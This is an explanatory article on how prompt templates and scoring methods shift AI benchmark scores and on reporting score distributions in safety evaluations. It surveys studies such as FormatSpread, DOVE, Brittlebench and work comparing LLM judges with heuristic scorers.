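# Reporting scores across many prompts instead of one in AI safety evaluations

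## Benchmark scores, prompts and safety thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to measure something about an AI language model, such as how much biology it knows or how often it helps with requests it should refuse. The result is usually a single percentage. Developers publish this score when they release a model, customers use it to compare products, and for the most capable models it has become part of the evidence on whether release is safe. The score also depends on the exact prompt text that the evaluator puts around the items. Replacing a colon with a dash can change the same model's score on the same questions. One proposed remedy is to test the model on the items with many different prompts and report the whole distribution of scores.

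### How a score comes about

An evaluator inserts each item into a prompt template, the fixed text and layout that surround every item in the run, and sends the result to the model. A scorer marks each response, in the simplest case with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The benchmark score is the average mark over all items.

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, the paper that introduced the PromptEval method for estimating such distributions cheaply, put this in symbols. Let $Y_{ij}$ be the mark that the model gets when item $j$ goes in through template $i$. With $J$ items, the score under template $i$ is

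$$S_i = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} Y_{ij}.$$

The subscript on $S$ indicates that each template has its own score. Anyone who reports a single number per model has picked one value of $i$ and left out the subscript that identifies the template.

Templates can differ in format, wording and few-shot examples. Format is the surface layout, including separators, spacing, casing and whether the answer options are labelled A to D or (i) to (iv). Wording is the phrasing of the instruction, so "Choose the correct answer" and "Which of these is right?" count as two templates even in an identical layout. Many templates contain few-shot examples, which are solved items placed before the one the model has to answer, and both the choice of examples and their order can vary. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how far such changes move scores, lists reordered examples and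 paraphrased instructions as template-level changes.

Prompt sensitivity is the change in a model's measured result when the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Romanou and colleagues count a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) also requires variants to share the answer format, the scoring mode and the amount of reasoning requested. Under this stricter rule, adding "think step by step" to a template makes a different test, since it may change what the test measures. The stricter rule seems better for comparing templates, because an evaluator who mixes step-by-step and direct-answer templates will find a large "prompt effect" that is partly an effect of letting the model work longer.

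The scoring method can also cause problems. Heuristic scoring grades by rule, for instance by matching the response against a stored answer or comparing the probabilities the model gives to the options. The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) attributes much of the reported prompt sensitivity to heuristic scoring, which can mark a right answer wrong because its phrasing is unexpected. An LLM judge has its own prompt, and rewording that prompt can also change the scores. This problem is separate from the tested model's prompt sensitivity. Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark varies the judge's prompt but keeps the tested model's responses fixed, so it gives no evidence about how sensitive the tested model is to its own prompts.

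### Three templates and four items

A small invented example shows what the choice of template can do. One model answers four items under each of three templates.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Template 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Template 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

For the same model and the same items, an evaluator using template 1 or 2 would report 50% and one using template 3 would report 75%, though neither would have made a mistake.

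The three templates form a prompt pool, and their scores (50%, 50% and 75%) form the model's performance distribution over that pool. The spread, which is the highest score minus the lowest, is 25 percentage points. The median, which is the middle score when the scores are sorted, is 50%. The mean is about 58%, which doesn't match any template's score.

The median is one case of a quantile, the score at or below which a given share of the templates fall. Maia Polo and colleagues define it through the function $F(x)$, the share of templates that score $x$ or less:

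$$Q(p) = \text{the smallest } x \text{ for which } F(x) \ge p.$$

In the table, $F(50\%)$ is two-thirds and $F(75\%)$ is 1, so every quantile up to the 66% quantile is a score of 50%, and every quantile from the 67% quantile upward is a score of 75%. With three templates, the 95% quantile is the maximum. It is more informative in a larger pool. Among 100 templates, it is the 95th score from the bottom, with five templates ranked above it. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could get out of the model, the median as typical performance, and the 5% quantile as what a user with no such skill might see. These interpretations assume that the pool resembles the prompts such people would write.

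Templates 1 and 2 have equal scores, but their marks differ on every item. If the pool held only those two, the spread would be zero and a reader would conclude that the prompt makes no difference. Item-by-item measures detect these differences. Romanou and colleagues split the total variance of the marks into a part from items that are consistently easy or hard and a part from marks that flip within an item as the prompt changes. Applied to the table, their formula attributes about nine-tenths of the variance to flips, although the scores span only 25 points. Prompts can therefore explain a large share of "performance variance" even when benchmark scores are fairly stable, so it is worth checking whether a paper measures variation in item marks or in benchmark scores.

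### Prompt effects and plain luck

The table has only one response per cell, a gap that would matter in a real study. Language models normally choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Evaluators can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but some remains. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, publishes guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* (2026) warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests, and advises several trials per item.

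With four items, luck alone could easily produce a table like the one above. If the model got each item right half the time under every template, the template would have no effect, but the three scores would still not all be equal in about 92% of runs. Real benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of items, which makes the average much less noisy, but the individual marks remain just as noisy, and that noise affects item-by-item measures. Romanou and colleagues ran each changed prompt once, so they treat their figure for the prompt's share of variance as an upper bound.

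How much this matters varies with the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) ran the same prompts many times and split the variance in the results by source. The prompt accounted for 36% of the variance in originality and repetition for 11%. For fluency, the prompt accounted for 4% and repetition for 34%, so an evaluator who took only one sample per prompt could have mistaken much of that noise for prompt sensitivity.

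The selection of items adds uncertainty as well, since a benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this "data variance" from the "prediction variance" that comes from re-sampling the model's answers. Messing's model adds the prompt. For $N$ items, $V$ templates and $R$ repeats of each combination, and without the terms for temperature, choice of model or judge, and leftover error, the variance of the average score is

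$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{prompt}}}{NV} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}{NVR}.$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance from one source, and its term shrinks as the number beneath it grows. The third term covers the pattern in templates 1 and 2, where the prompt changes which items the model gets right without changing how many. Adding items shrinks every term except the second, the prompt term. With a single template, $V$ is 1 and the prompt term stays at full size however many items the benchmark has. An ordinary error bar, computed from the number of items, leaves this term out.

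The formula does not show whether that term is large enough to matter. On MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, Messing found that average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt variants. In an extreme case, Sclar and colleagues reported in 2023 that formatting changes in prompts for open-source models produced a gap of 76 points.

### What a model does and what it can do

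Safety evaluations measure either capabilities or propensities, and the case for reporting a distribution of scores may not be the same for both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, say a model has a capability if it would usually succeed at the task if it tried, and define its propensities as its behavioural tendencies. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in making a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. The EU's code for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also lists the two separately. The capabilities include offensive hacking and the ability to evade human oversight, while the propensities include discriminatory bias and a tendency to use abilities in harmful ways, such as to deceive.

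A tendency test measures whether a model refuses, deceives or flatters. Its score is often a harmful-response rate, the share of test requests to which a scorer grades the model's response as harmful. If a 1 in the table stands for a harmful response, the rates are 50%, 50% and 75%. The high quantiles are now the bad end, so the skilled prompt writer at the 95% quantile is a safety concern. The variation is also a finding. If a model declines a request in one phrasing and grants it in another, its tendency depends on phrasing, so no single template gives the correct score and the differences between templates are not measurement error.

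The same marks can be read differently if the test is meant to measure whether the model can do these tasks at all. The model answered every item correctly under at least one of the three templates, so one could argue for a score of 100%, which is higher than its score under any single template. The argument is weaker for multiple-choice items, because a model that guessed among four options would get at least one success in three tries on 58% of them. It is stronger for tasks that nobody completes by accident, such as writing a working exploit. Low scores on a capability test are also ambiguous. A 0 may mean that the model lacks the ability, that the template confused it, or that it declined to answer, in which case the score reflects a tendency rather than an ability. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities therefore work on elicitation, which means trying to bring out a model's full ability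 through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment if it reaches none of the specified levels. If it reaches one, it needs measures such as tighter security or limits on its use.

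The evidence for such a decision is often indirect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that nobody can check whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but an evaluator can check whether the model helps people pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. Suppose a developer treats a score of 60% on such a test as a warning sign. In the three-template table, the median score is below 60% and the best template's score is above it. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) explain that a test that misses a dangerous ability can lead to a risky release, while an overly strict one restricts a useful model unnecessarily. They also ask that experts be able to agree, once the results are in, on whether the model has crossed the threshold. A 60% threshold with no specified template or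 quantile fails that requirement. In practice, Google may also base its warning levels on expert assessment and other information, not just benchmark scores.

Official guidance does not settle whether a distribution of scores should replace the single score in safety evaluations, or whether the answer for tests of what a model tends to do also holds for tests of what it can do. NAAIMES recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It also says that how strictly evaluators should standardise prompts depends on what they want to learn, because a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. Any statistic covers only the prompts that evaluators tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) observes that the worst behaviour found in a safety assessment is typically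 only a lower bound on the worst harm possible, and a hundred polite rewordings may differ greatly from what a determined attacker would type.

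## How much formatting, wording and example order change scores

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the 76-point gap mentioned above. It was the largest gap in their main experiment on 53 tasks, and the model tested, LLaMA-2-13B, is now several generations old. Later studies changed more aspects of the prompt, tested stronger models, and typically report much smaller figures. Comparing the figures takes some care because some researchers report the gap between the best and worst prompts' scores, while others report a standard deviation or the drop from a clean baseline. Scores also vary far more on one narrow task than on a large benchmark.

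### Formatting alone

To isolate the effect of formatting, Sclar and colleagues needed many layouts that clearly left the question unchanged, so they wrote a grammar, a set of rules that builds every permitted format from standard parts. The basic part is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A format joins several fields with a spacer, such as a comma or a line break. Lists of answer options add a numbering style (A, a, 1 or I) and a wrapper around each number or letter, as in (A) or [A].

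Two formats are equivalent if they contain the same fields with the same descriptors in the same order. Separators, spacing, capitalization and numbering can differ, but the descriptor "Passage" can't become "Text", because a synonym might shift the meaning. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction changes to match. Other rules exclude layouts that few people would write, such as one with a line break after "Input:" but with "Output:" on the same line as the input text.

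The 53 tasks came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of tasks with human-written instructions, and each asks the model to choose from a limited set of answers. For each task, the researchers fixed the few-shot examples and their order, so the 76-point difference is due to formatting alone. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points across models and numbers of examples. One task in five had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. The effect remained with larger models, more examples and extra training to follow instructions.

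The spread between the best and worst formats can grow but not shrink as more formats are tested, since a new format may score above or below all the others. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 formats would add at least 5 points to the spread in about 17% of tasks. Spreads from pools of different sizes are therefore not comparable, and the ten-format figures are lower bounds. Testing hundreds of formats in full takes a lot of compute, though, because each one requires a complete run of the benchmark.

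Their tool, FormatSpread, reduces the cost by searching only for the two extremes. It treats the formats like slot machines with unknown payout rates and decides which one to try next by a method called Thompson sampling. For each format $i$ it keeps a probability distribution over the accuracy $\theta_i$ that the format would have on the full task. If the model has answered $s_i$ of $n_i$ items correctly so far under that format, the distribution is

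$$\theta_i \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + s_i,\; \beta + n_i - s_i),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ encode a starting guess based on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round the program draws one random value from every format's distribution, picks the format with the highest draw, and runs it on a small batch of items that it has not yet used with that format. Then it updates the counts. A format with little data has a wide distribution and so occasionally gets a high draw and another trial, while a format that keeps doing badly drops out. Half the budget goes to finding the best format. The other half goes to finding the worst, by picking the lowest draw instead, and this second search starts from the counts of the first.

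With 320 formats and a budget of 51,200 answers, the search estimated the spread to within 1 point of its true value, while dividing the same budget equally among the formats came within 4 points. The search doesn't estimate the scores between the extremes, where most formats lie. When Sclar and colleagues ran 500 formats on LLaMA-2-7B, the standard deviation in the median task was about 4 points, much smaller than the spreads.

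The larger pool of 320 formats produced larger spreads. LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The researchers had to score GPT-3.5 by matching the start of its text against the answer, because they could not see all of its answer probabilities. On the other models, text matching gave larger spreads than comparing probabilities, so the smaller median for GPT-3.5 probably reflects a real difference between the models.

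The most striking case is a task in which the model classifies the stereotype in a short passage as concerning gender, profession, race or religion. The two formats below differ only in the character after each field name.

| Format | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| passage:[text], line break, answer:[text] | 4.3% |
| passage [text], line break, answer [text] | 82.6% |

Random guessing among four labels would score about 25%, so the format with colons scored below chance. A likely explanation is that the colons pushed the model towards one label that is seldom correct. When the researchers scored by text matching instead, the format with colons did better, with 61.2% against 33.2% for the one without.

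Most single formatting changes don't move accuracy much. Sclar and colleagues made 30 such changes in each task, and 11% of them moved accuracy by 5 points or more, or 24% when answers were scored by text matching. They found no rule for predicting which changes matter. Separators and numbering styles had the most influence individually, while capitalization almost never predicted accuracy on its own. When they changed one feature of a format and then a second, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three scores were in random order. An evaluator therefore can't improve a format step by step, and two nearly identical formats may score very differently.

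For anyone comparing models, reversals in ranking matter more than the extremes. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points under another format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant on 1,000 items, so an ordinary significance test would have supported either conclusion, depending on the format.

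Giving every model the same format does not make a comparison fair, because the format may suit some models better than others. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores across formats when comparing models, but they accept a single format when a developer is building a product on one model and has found a format that works.

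### The order of the examples

The order of few-shot examples can also change scores, even when the format and wording stay the same. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four solved examples from SST-2, a benchmark in which the model labels snippets from reviews as positive or negative. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 in several sizes, from 0.1 to 175 billion parameters. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, and others gave around 50%, which is chance level.

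On most of the failing prompts, the model gave one label far too often. The same bias may explain why accuracy on the stereotype task fell well below chance. Correcting the bias raised accuracy a good deal, but the order of the examples still made a large difference.

Larger models varied less on some tasks. On SST-2, the standard deviation across orders and example sets was 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. On Subj, another classification task, the largest model still had a standard deviation of 7.3. Adding more examples to the prompt did not reliably reduce the variation. Good orders also did not transfer between models. One order that gave 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 model gave 51.6% on the next size down.

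Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested the effect of example order on newer models, including GPT-5-nano (a small version of GPT-5) and open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They drew ten sets of examples for each task and put each set in ten orders. The average standard deviation in scores was 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 when the set changed. For GPT-5-nano, order mattered slightly more, with 2.3 points from reordering and 2.0 from changing the set. The best order for one mathematics benchmark was no better than a random order on another.

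The effect of example order persists, but it is far smaller than it was. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best and worst of 24 orders should differ by about 8 points, compared with 35 or more in the cases that Lu and colleagues found. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and different numbers of examples.

Even the 2 points may overstate the order effect for a large benchmark. Li and colleagues computed each score from 500 items. If a fifth of those items flipped between right and wrong at random whenever the order changed, the scores would have a standard deviation of 1 point even if no order were better than another. With several thousand items, the same rate of flipping would barely change the score. Li and colleagues did not test full-size commercial models, so the size of the order effect in frontier models can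 only be extrapolated.

### Narrow tasks and whole benchmarks

The same arithmetic explains the results of Maia Polo and colleagues on MMLU, the benchmark of academic knowledge. They tested 15 open models on all 57 subjects, about 14,000 items, using 100 templates that differed only in separators, spaces and similar marks. Within a single subject, the gap between the best and worst template averaged around 10 points for most models. Over the whole benchmark, the gap was small, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template.

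To see how both can be true, split the score of template $i$ on subject $k$ into three parts:

$$S_{ik} = m_k + a_i + b_{ik}.$$

Here $m_k$ is the model's average on the subject, $a_i$ is the template's general effect, which is the same in every subject, and $b_{ik}$ is whatever the template adds or subtracts in this subject only. The overall score is an average over $K$ subjects. If the subject-specific effects are independent of one another, the variance of the overall score across templates is

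$$\sigma_a^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K}.$$

Averaging across subjects leaves a template's general effect unchanged, but its subject-specific effects mostly cancel, because a template that lowers scores in law may raise them in chemistry. With 57 subjects, averaging shrinks the standard deviation of the subject-specific part by a factor of $\sqrt{57}$, or about 7.5. A spread of 10 points that came entirely from subject-specific effects would fall to about 1.3 points, close to the 1.4-point range Messing found on MMLU with four prompt variants.

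Maia Polo and colleagues ranked the templates within each subject and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). For Llama-3-70B-Instruct it was 0.10, so the templates that did well in one subject mostly did not do well in others. The highest value was 0.45, for Gemma-7B-it, which did best with templates that had a lot of commas. For a model like that, a template's effect is more consistent across subjects, so averaging over subjects cancels out less of the difference between templates. The best templates also differed between models.

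Some of the subject-specific variation may be due to chance. An average MMLU subject has about 250 items. If a fifth of them switched randomly between right and wrong from template to template, the best and worst of 100 templates would differ by about 7 points in a typical subject and by about 1 point on the whole benchmark. A good part of the 10 points may therefore come from borderline items rather than from a real fit between a layout and a field of knowledge.

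The cause matters little to someone running a small test, because the reported score changes either way. A virology test with two hundred questions is like a single subject of MMLU, so the stability of MMLU's overall score isn't evidence that one template is enough for such a test.

*DOVE*, a 2025 dataset from Habba, Arviv and colleagues, covers more kinds of change at once. It varies the labels, separators and order of the answer options, the wording of the instruction, and whether the prompt contains no examples or five. Together, these choices give more than 6,500 versions of each item. The dataset includes 100 items from each of 78 datasets and over 250 million responses, mainly from open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

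Differences of more than 10 points were common. The rewording results are the most useful addition, because FormatSpread and the MMLU experiment did not vary wording. For Mistral-7B, the choice among 13 phrasings of the instruction changed accuracy by 8 points, averaged over all the other kinds of change, so a few borderline items are unlikely to explain the gap.

The extremes in DOVE need more caution. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, one model, OLMo, scored anywhere from 1% to 99%. One of the option orders tested always places the correct answer first. A model that strongly favors the first option would score close to 100% under that order and close to zero if the correct answer were always somewhere else. This probably accounts for much of the range, although Habba and colleagues do not break the figure down. Favoring the first option is a real weakness, but no evaluator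 would put every correct answer in the same place, so the 98-point range is a poor guide to how much an ordinary choice of template matters. Each DOVE score also rests on only 100 items, so changing one answer from right to wrong moves it by a percentage point.

In the datasets that Habba and colleagues compared, the range of scores was narrower with five examples in the prompt than with none, but it stayed above 20 points. Adding examples therefore makes scores somewhat more stable when the layout changes, but introduces the smaller problem of how to order them. The FormatSpread results for LLaMA-2-70B were less encouraging, as a quarter of the tasks still had a spread of 31 points or more with five examples.

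DOVE also shows that the original MMLU prompt overstates typical performance for at least one model, Mistral-7B. With that prompt, the model scored more than one standard deviation above its own average in 35 of the 57 subjects. If the prompt were an ordinary member of the pool and scores followed a bell curve, this would happen in about nine subjects. A likely reason is that models often see the original layout in training, but the data can't confirm this.

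Habba and colleagues found questions that a model got wrong in every version of the prompt. Failure across thousands of versions is much better evidence that a model can't answer a question than failure on one, although all the versions are plain multiple-choice prompts.

### Newer and larger models

All these measurements rely mainly on open models or on commercial ones that their developers replaced long ago. Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues updated in October 2026, includes two much stronger models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. Its main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt.

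The 15 changes fall into four groups. Word-level changes damage the question with typos, missing function words, stray spaces, or merged and split words. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks before and after the prompt. Augmentation adds material, such as a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. For paraphrasing, the researchers used another language model, GPT-4o, to reword the question. The table gives the points lost to the most harmful change in each group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

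| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32b | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The headline figures, 2.58 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.13 for GPT-5, are the averages of each row. Romanou and colleagues print them as percentages, but they are percentage points of accuracy. Because they average only the worst case from each group, they are higher than the average loss across all 15 changes weighted equally, which is about 1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 for GPT-5.

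The results for each group of changes matter more than the averages, because the groups measure different things. An evaluator choosing a template might well reword an instruction, but would not send the model a question full of typos. By default, Brittlebench gives every word a 50% chance of a typo, much more than most users make. The changes also alter the items themselves, not just the template around them. Typos lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.3 points and spaces scattered through the text lowered it by 6.5, while none of the three kinds of paraphrase lowered it by more than 0.4. Padding the prompt with spaces raised the score by 1.5 points.

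GPT-5 seems more fragile, losing 4.6 to 5.7 points from paraphrasing, but this result is shaky. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, a setting people don't use for hard problems. The loss also varies so much between benchmarks that their 95% interval for the worst paraphrase runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. They ran each prompt only once, so part of any gap could be ordinary variation between runs of the same prompt.

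Romanou and colleagues tested whether step-by-step reasoning would make Claude Opus 4.5's scores more stable, using three of the most harmful word-level changes. Accuracy rose, but the loss from the changes fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. An LLM judge also found that the reasoning was worse on the altered questions, which may be why it helped so little.

Brittlebench's split of the variance between items and prompts follows from a short formula. Let $\bar{Y}_j$ be the share of prompt versions under which the model gets item $j$ right. For marks of 0 and 1, the total variance is

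$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_j(\bar{Y}_j)}_{\text{item part}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \bar{Y}_j\,(1-\bar{Y}_j)}_{\text{prompt part}}.$$

Items that the model always gets right or always gets wrong add nothing to the prompt part, and items it gets right half the time add the most. The brittleness score, which is the prompt part divided by the total, was roughly one half for most of the open-weight models and above one quarter for the two commercial ones.

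A benchmark score can stay the same across prompts even when the brittleness score is high. Templates 1 and 2 in the earlier table of invented marks both give a benchmark score of 50%, but their brittleness score would be 100%. Something similar may be happening on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where prompts account for more than half of the variance. Romanou and colleagues suggest that many models have already reached similar competence on these benchmarks, so the main remaining difference between them is sensitivity to the prompt. They also note that harsher changes would automatically raise the brittleness score, so the score is a way to compare models within Brittlebench, not a fixed property of a model.

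A single change altered a benchmark's ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. These rankings exclude Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Any swap counts as an alteration, but the average rank correlation shows how much the order changed. It is 1 for identical rankings, and one swap of neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation gave 0.91, so most models stayed in place or moved by one. Padding with line breaks gave 0.63, which indicates a substantial reordering.

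Scores on coding tasks can also fall because the model copies damaged words from the prompt into its code. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, word-level changes to the prompt cut Llama-3.3-70B's score from 47.6% to 1.8%. The model used names such as "numbe r" in its programs, which then would not run even where the logic was right. A drop like this is a poor measure of programming ability, and it isn't evidence that scores depend on harmless formatting choices.

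Several of the older figures no longer describe frontier models. The gaps of 76 and 87.6 points were measured on LLaMA-2, the gap of 56.2 points on GPT-3.5, and the 35-point swings from reordering examples on GPT-2 and the smaller versions of GPT-3. The 10-point spreads within MMLU subjects come from open models of 2024 and earlier. Averaging over subjects should cancel template effects in newer models too, but those effects may well be smaller. Even Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 date from 2025, and stronger models have followed them.

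However, the fall from 56 points to about 5 overstates the improvement. The 56 points are the largest gap on any of 53 tasks after a deliberate search through 320 formats, whereas the 5 points are an average over six benchmarks, from 15 changes that were not chosen to lower GPT-5's scores. None of those 15 alters the separator after each field name or the numbering style of the answer options, the two features that affected scores most in FormatSpread. A similar search on a current model could find larger gaps than Brittlebench did, particularly on a narrow task.

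## How much of the variation comes from the scoring method

A gap between two templates can arise in two ways. The model may answer differently, or it may give equally good answers in a form that the scorer handles badly. The benchmark score alone can't separate the two. Let $c_i$ be the share of items that the model truly gets right under template $i$, $h_i$ the share of those right answers that the scorer marks as right, and $f_i$ the share of wrong answers that it also marks as right. Then

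$$S_i = c_i h_i + (1-c_i) f_i.$$

A perfect scorer has $h_i = 1$ and $f_i = 0$, so the score equals $c_i$. Suppose the model is right on 90% of items under every template, and the scorer accepts all of the right answers under one template but only half under another. If it never accepts a wrong answer, the scores are 90% and 45%, although the model is equally accurate under both templates.

### How a right answer gets a wrong mark

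Text matching is the simplest kind of heuristic scoring. Responses on NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about novels and film scripts, are commonly scored with F1, which measures word overlap with the stored answer on a scale from 0 to 1. If the stored answer is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", only one of the two words matches and the response gets 0.5. A template that encourages digits will therefore score higher than one that encourages number words.

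Option-probability scoring, also called log-likelihood scoring, fails differently. Instead of having the model write an answer, the evaluator reads the probability the model gives each option as the next piece of text and counts the most probable option as its choice. This works well if the option label would naturally come next. However, one template in *Flaw or Artifact?* asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option". A model that follows this instruction puts nearly all of its probability on the word "I", so the comparison of labels A to D depends on the tiny remainder. The label A might come out ahead because many English sentences start with that word, even if the model was about to write "I have chosen option C".

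### The same tests with an LLM judge

To measure how much prompt sensitivity comes from such errors, Hua, Tang and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. Four were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and three were commercial models such as GPT-4.1-mini. They compared heuristic scoring, where it was available, with scoring by an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the judge the question, the stored answer and the model's response, and had it label whether the two answers matched.

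The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Under option-probability scoring, the open model Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90.3% and the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so under the worst template, option-probability scoring gave almost no information about the model's ability.

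The paper's text gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which can't be right. The range of $n$ scores with standard deviation $s$ is at most $s\sqrt{2n}$, which is 2.3 points for 12 templates and the standard deviation of 0.46 points in the paper's table. A misplaced decimal point would explain the error.

Model rankings also became more stable on most benchmarks. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 again means identical rankings.

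| Benchmark | Models ranked | Heuristic scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | four open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | four open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | four open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | one open, three commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | all seven | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of the open models still depends a good deal on the template. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes the commercial models, and a ranking is easier to reproduce when some models are much stronger than others.

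In the multiple-choice comparison, the judge grades a written answer, while option-probability scoring doesn't have the model write one, so some of the improvement may come from the writing rather than the judge. The MATH result supports this. The heuristic there extracts the final expression, simplifies it algebraically and checks whether it is equivalent to the stored answer, and its rankings are as stable as the judge's. The instability therefore seems to come from crude rules rather than from rule-based scoring in general, and an evaluator with stored answers could probably get most of the judge's benefit from a careful parser.

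Some of the large gaps measured on older models probably came from scoring errors too. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, switching to the judge cut the standard deviation across prompts from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%. The FormatSpread results are probably less affected, because the few-shot examples in those prompts showed the model what form its answer should take.

### Stable averages and unstable items

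Hua and colleagues also had three students mark a sample of responses by hand. For each benchmark, the sample contained one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The share of questions that got the same mark under every template was 88% on SimpleQA, 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA, 68% on MATH, 66% on NarrativeQA and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

The students agreed closely with one another on GPQA Diamond, so most of the changes there are real changes in the answer. On 24 of the 50 questions, at least one change of template changed whether Gemma-2 answered correctly. The paper's conclusion that templates have minimal impact on correctness therefore holds only for averages, which can stay steady while results on individual questions change, as with templates 1 and 2 in the invented example.

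Requiring identical marks under all 12 templates is a strict standard, because a question fails it if even one template changes the mark. Gemma-2 is also a small model that must often have been guessing on graduate-level questions, and its marks were much steadier on ARC-Challenge, where it answered most questions correctly. The instability is probably concentrated in questions near the limit of what a model can answer, which are also the most useful questions for measuring that limit.

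Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge made little difference to the results on ARC-Challenge, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash's own answers. For those, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points with Gemini as the judge and 0.5 with GPT-4o-mini.

### When there is no stored answer

All of these judges had a correct answer to compare with. Tests of harmful behaviour usually don't have one, so the judge has to assess whether a response is harmful without it. Using fixed rules instead of a judge doesn't help. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports that a detector based on fixed phrases labelled under 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. The LLM judge in the same study agreed well with a human annotator on 185 responses, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the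 agreement expected by chance.

Good agreement under one judge prompt does not show what would happen under another. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested the effect of changing the prompt. Six models each answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench once, and one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded those same responses under 12 judge prompts. The prompts asked for either a claim-by-claim assessment or one overall verdict, with or without an expert persona for the judge, and each of the four combinations came in three wordings. All 12 prompts defined a harmful response as one with specific, actionable information that enables the requested behaviour.

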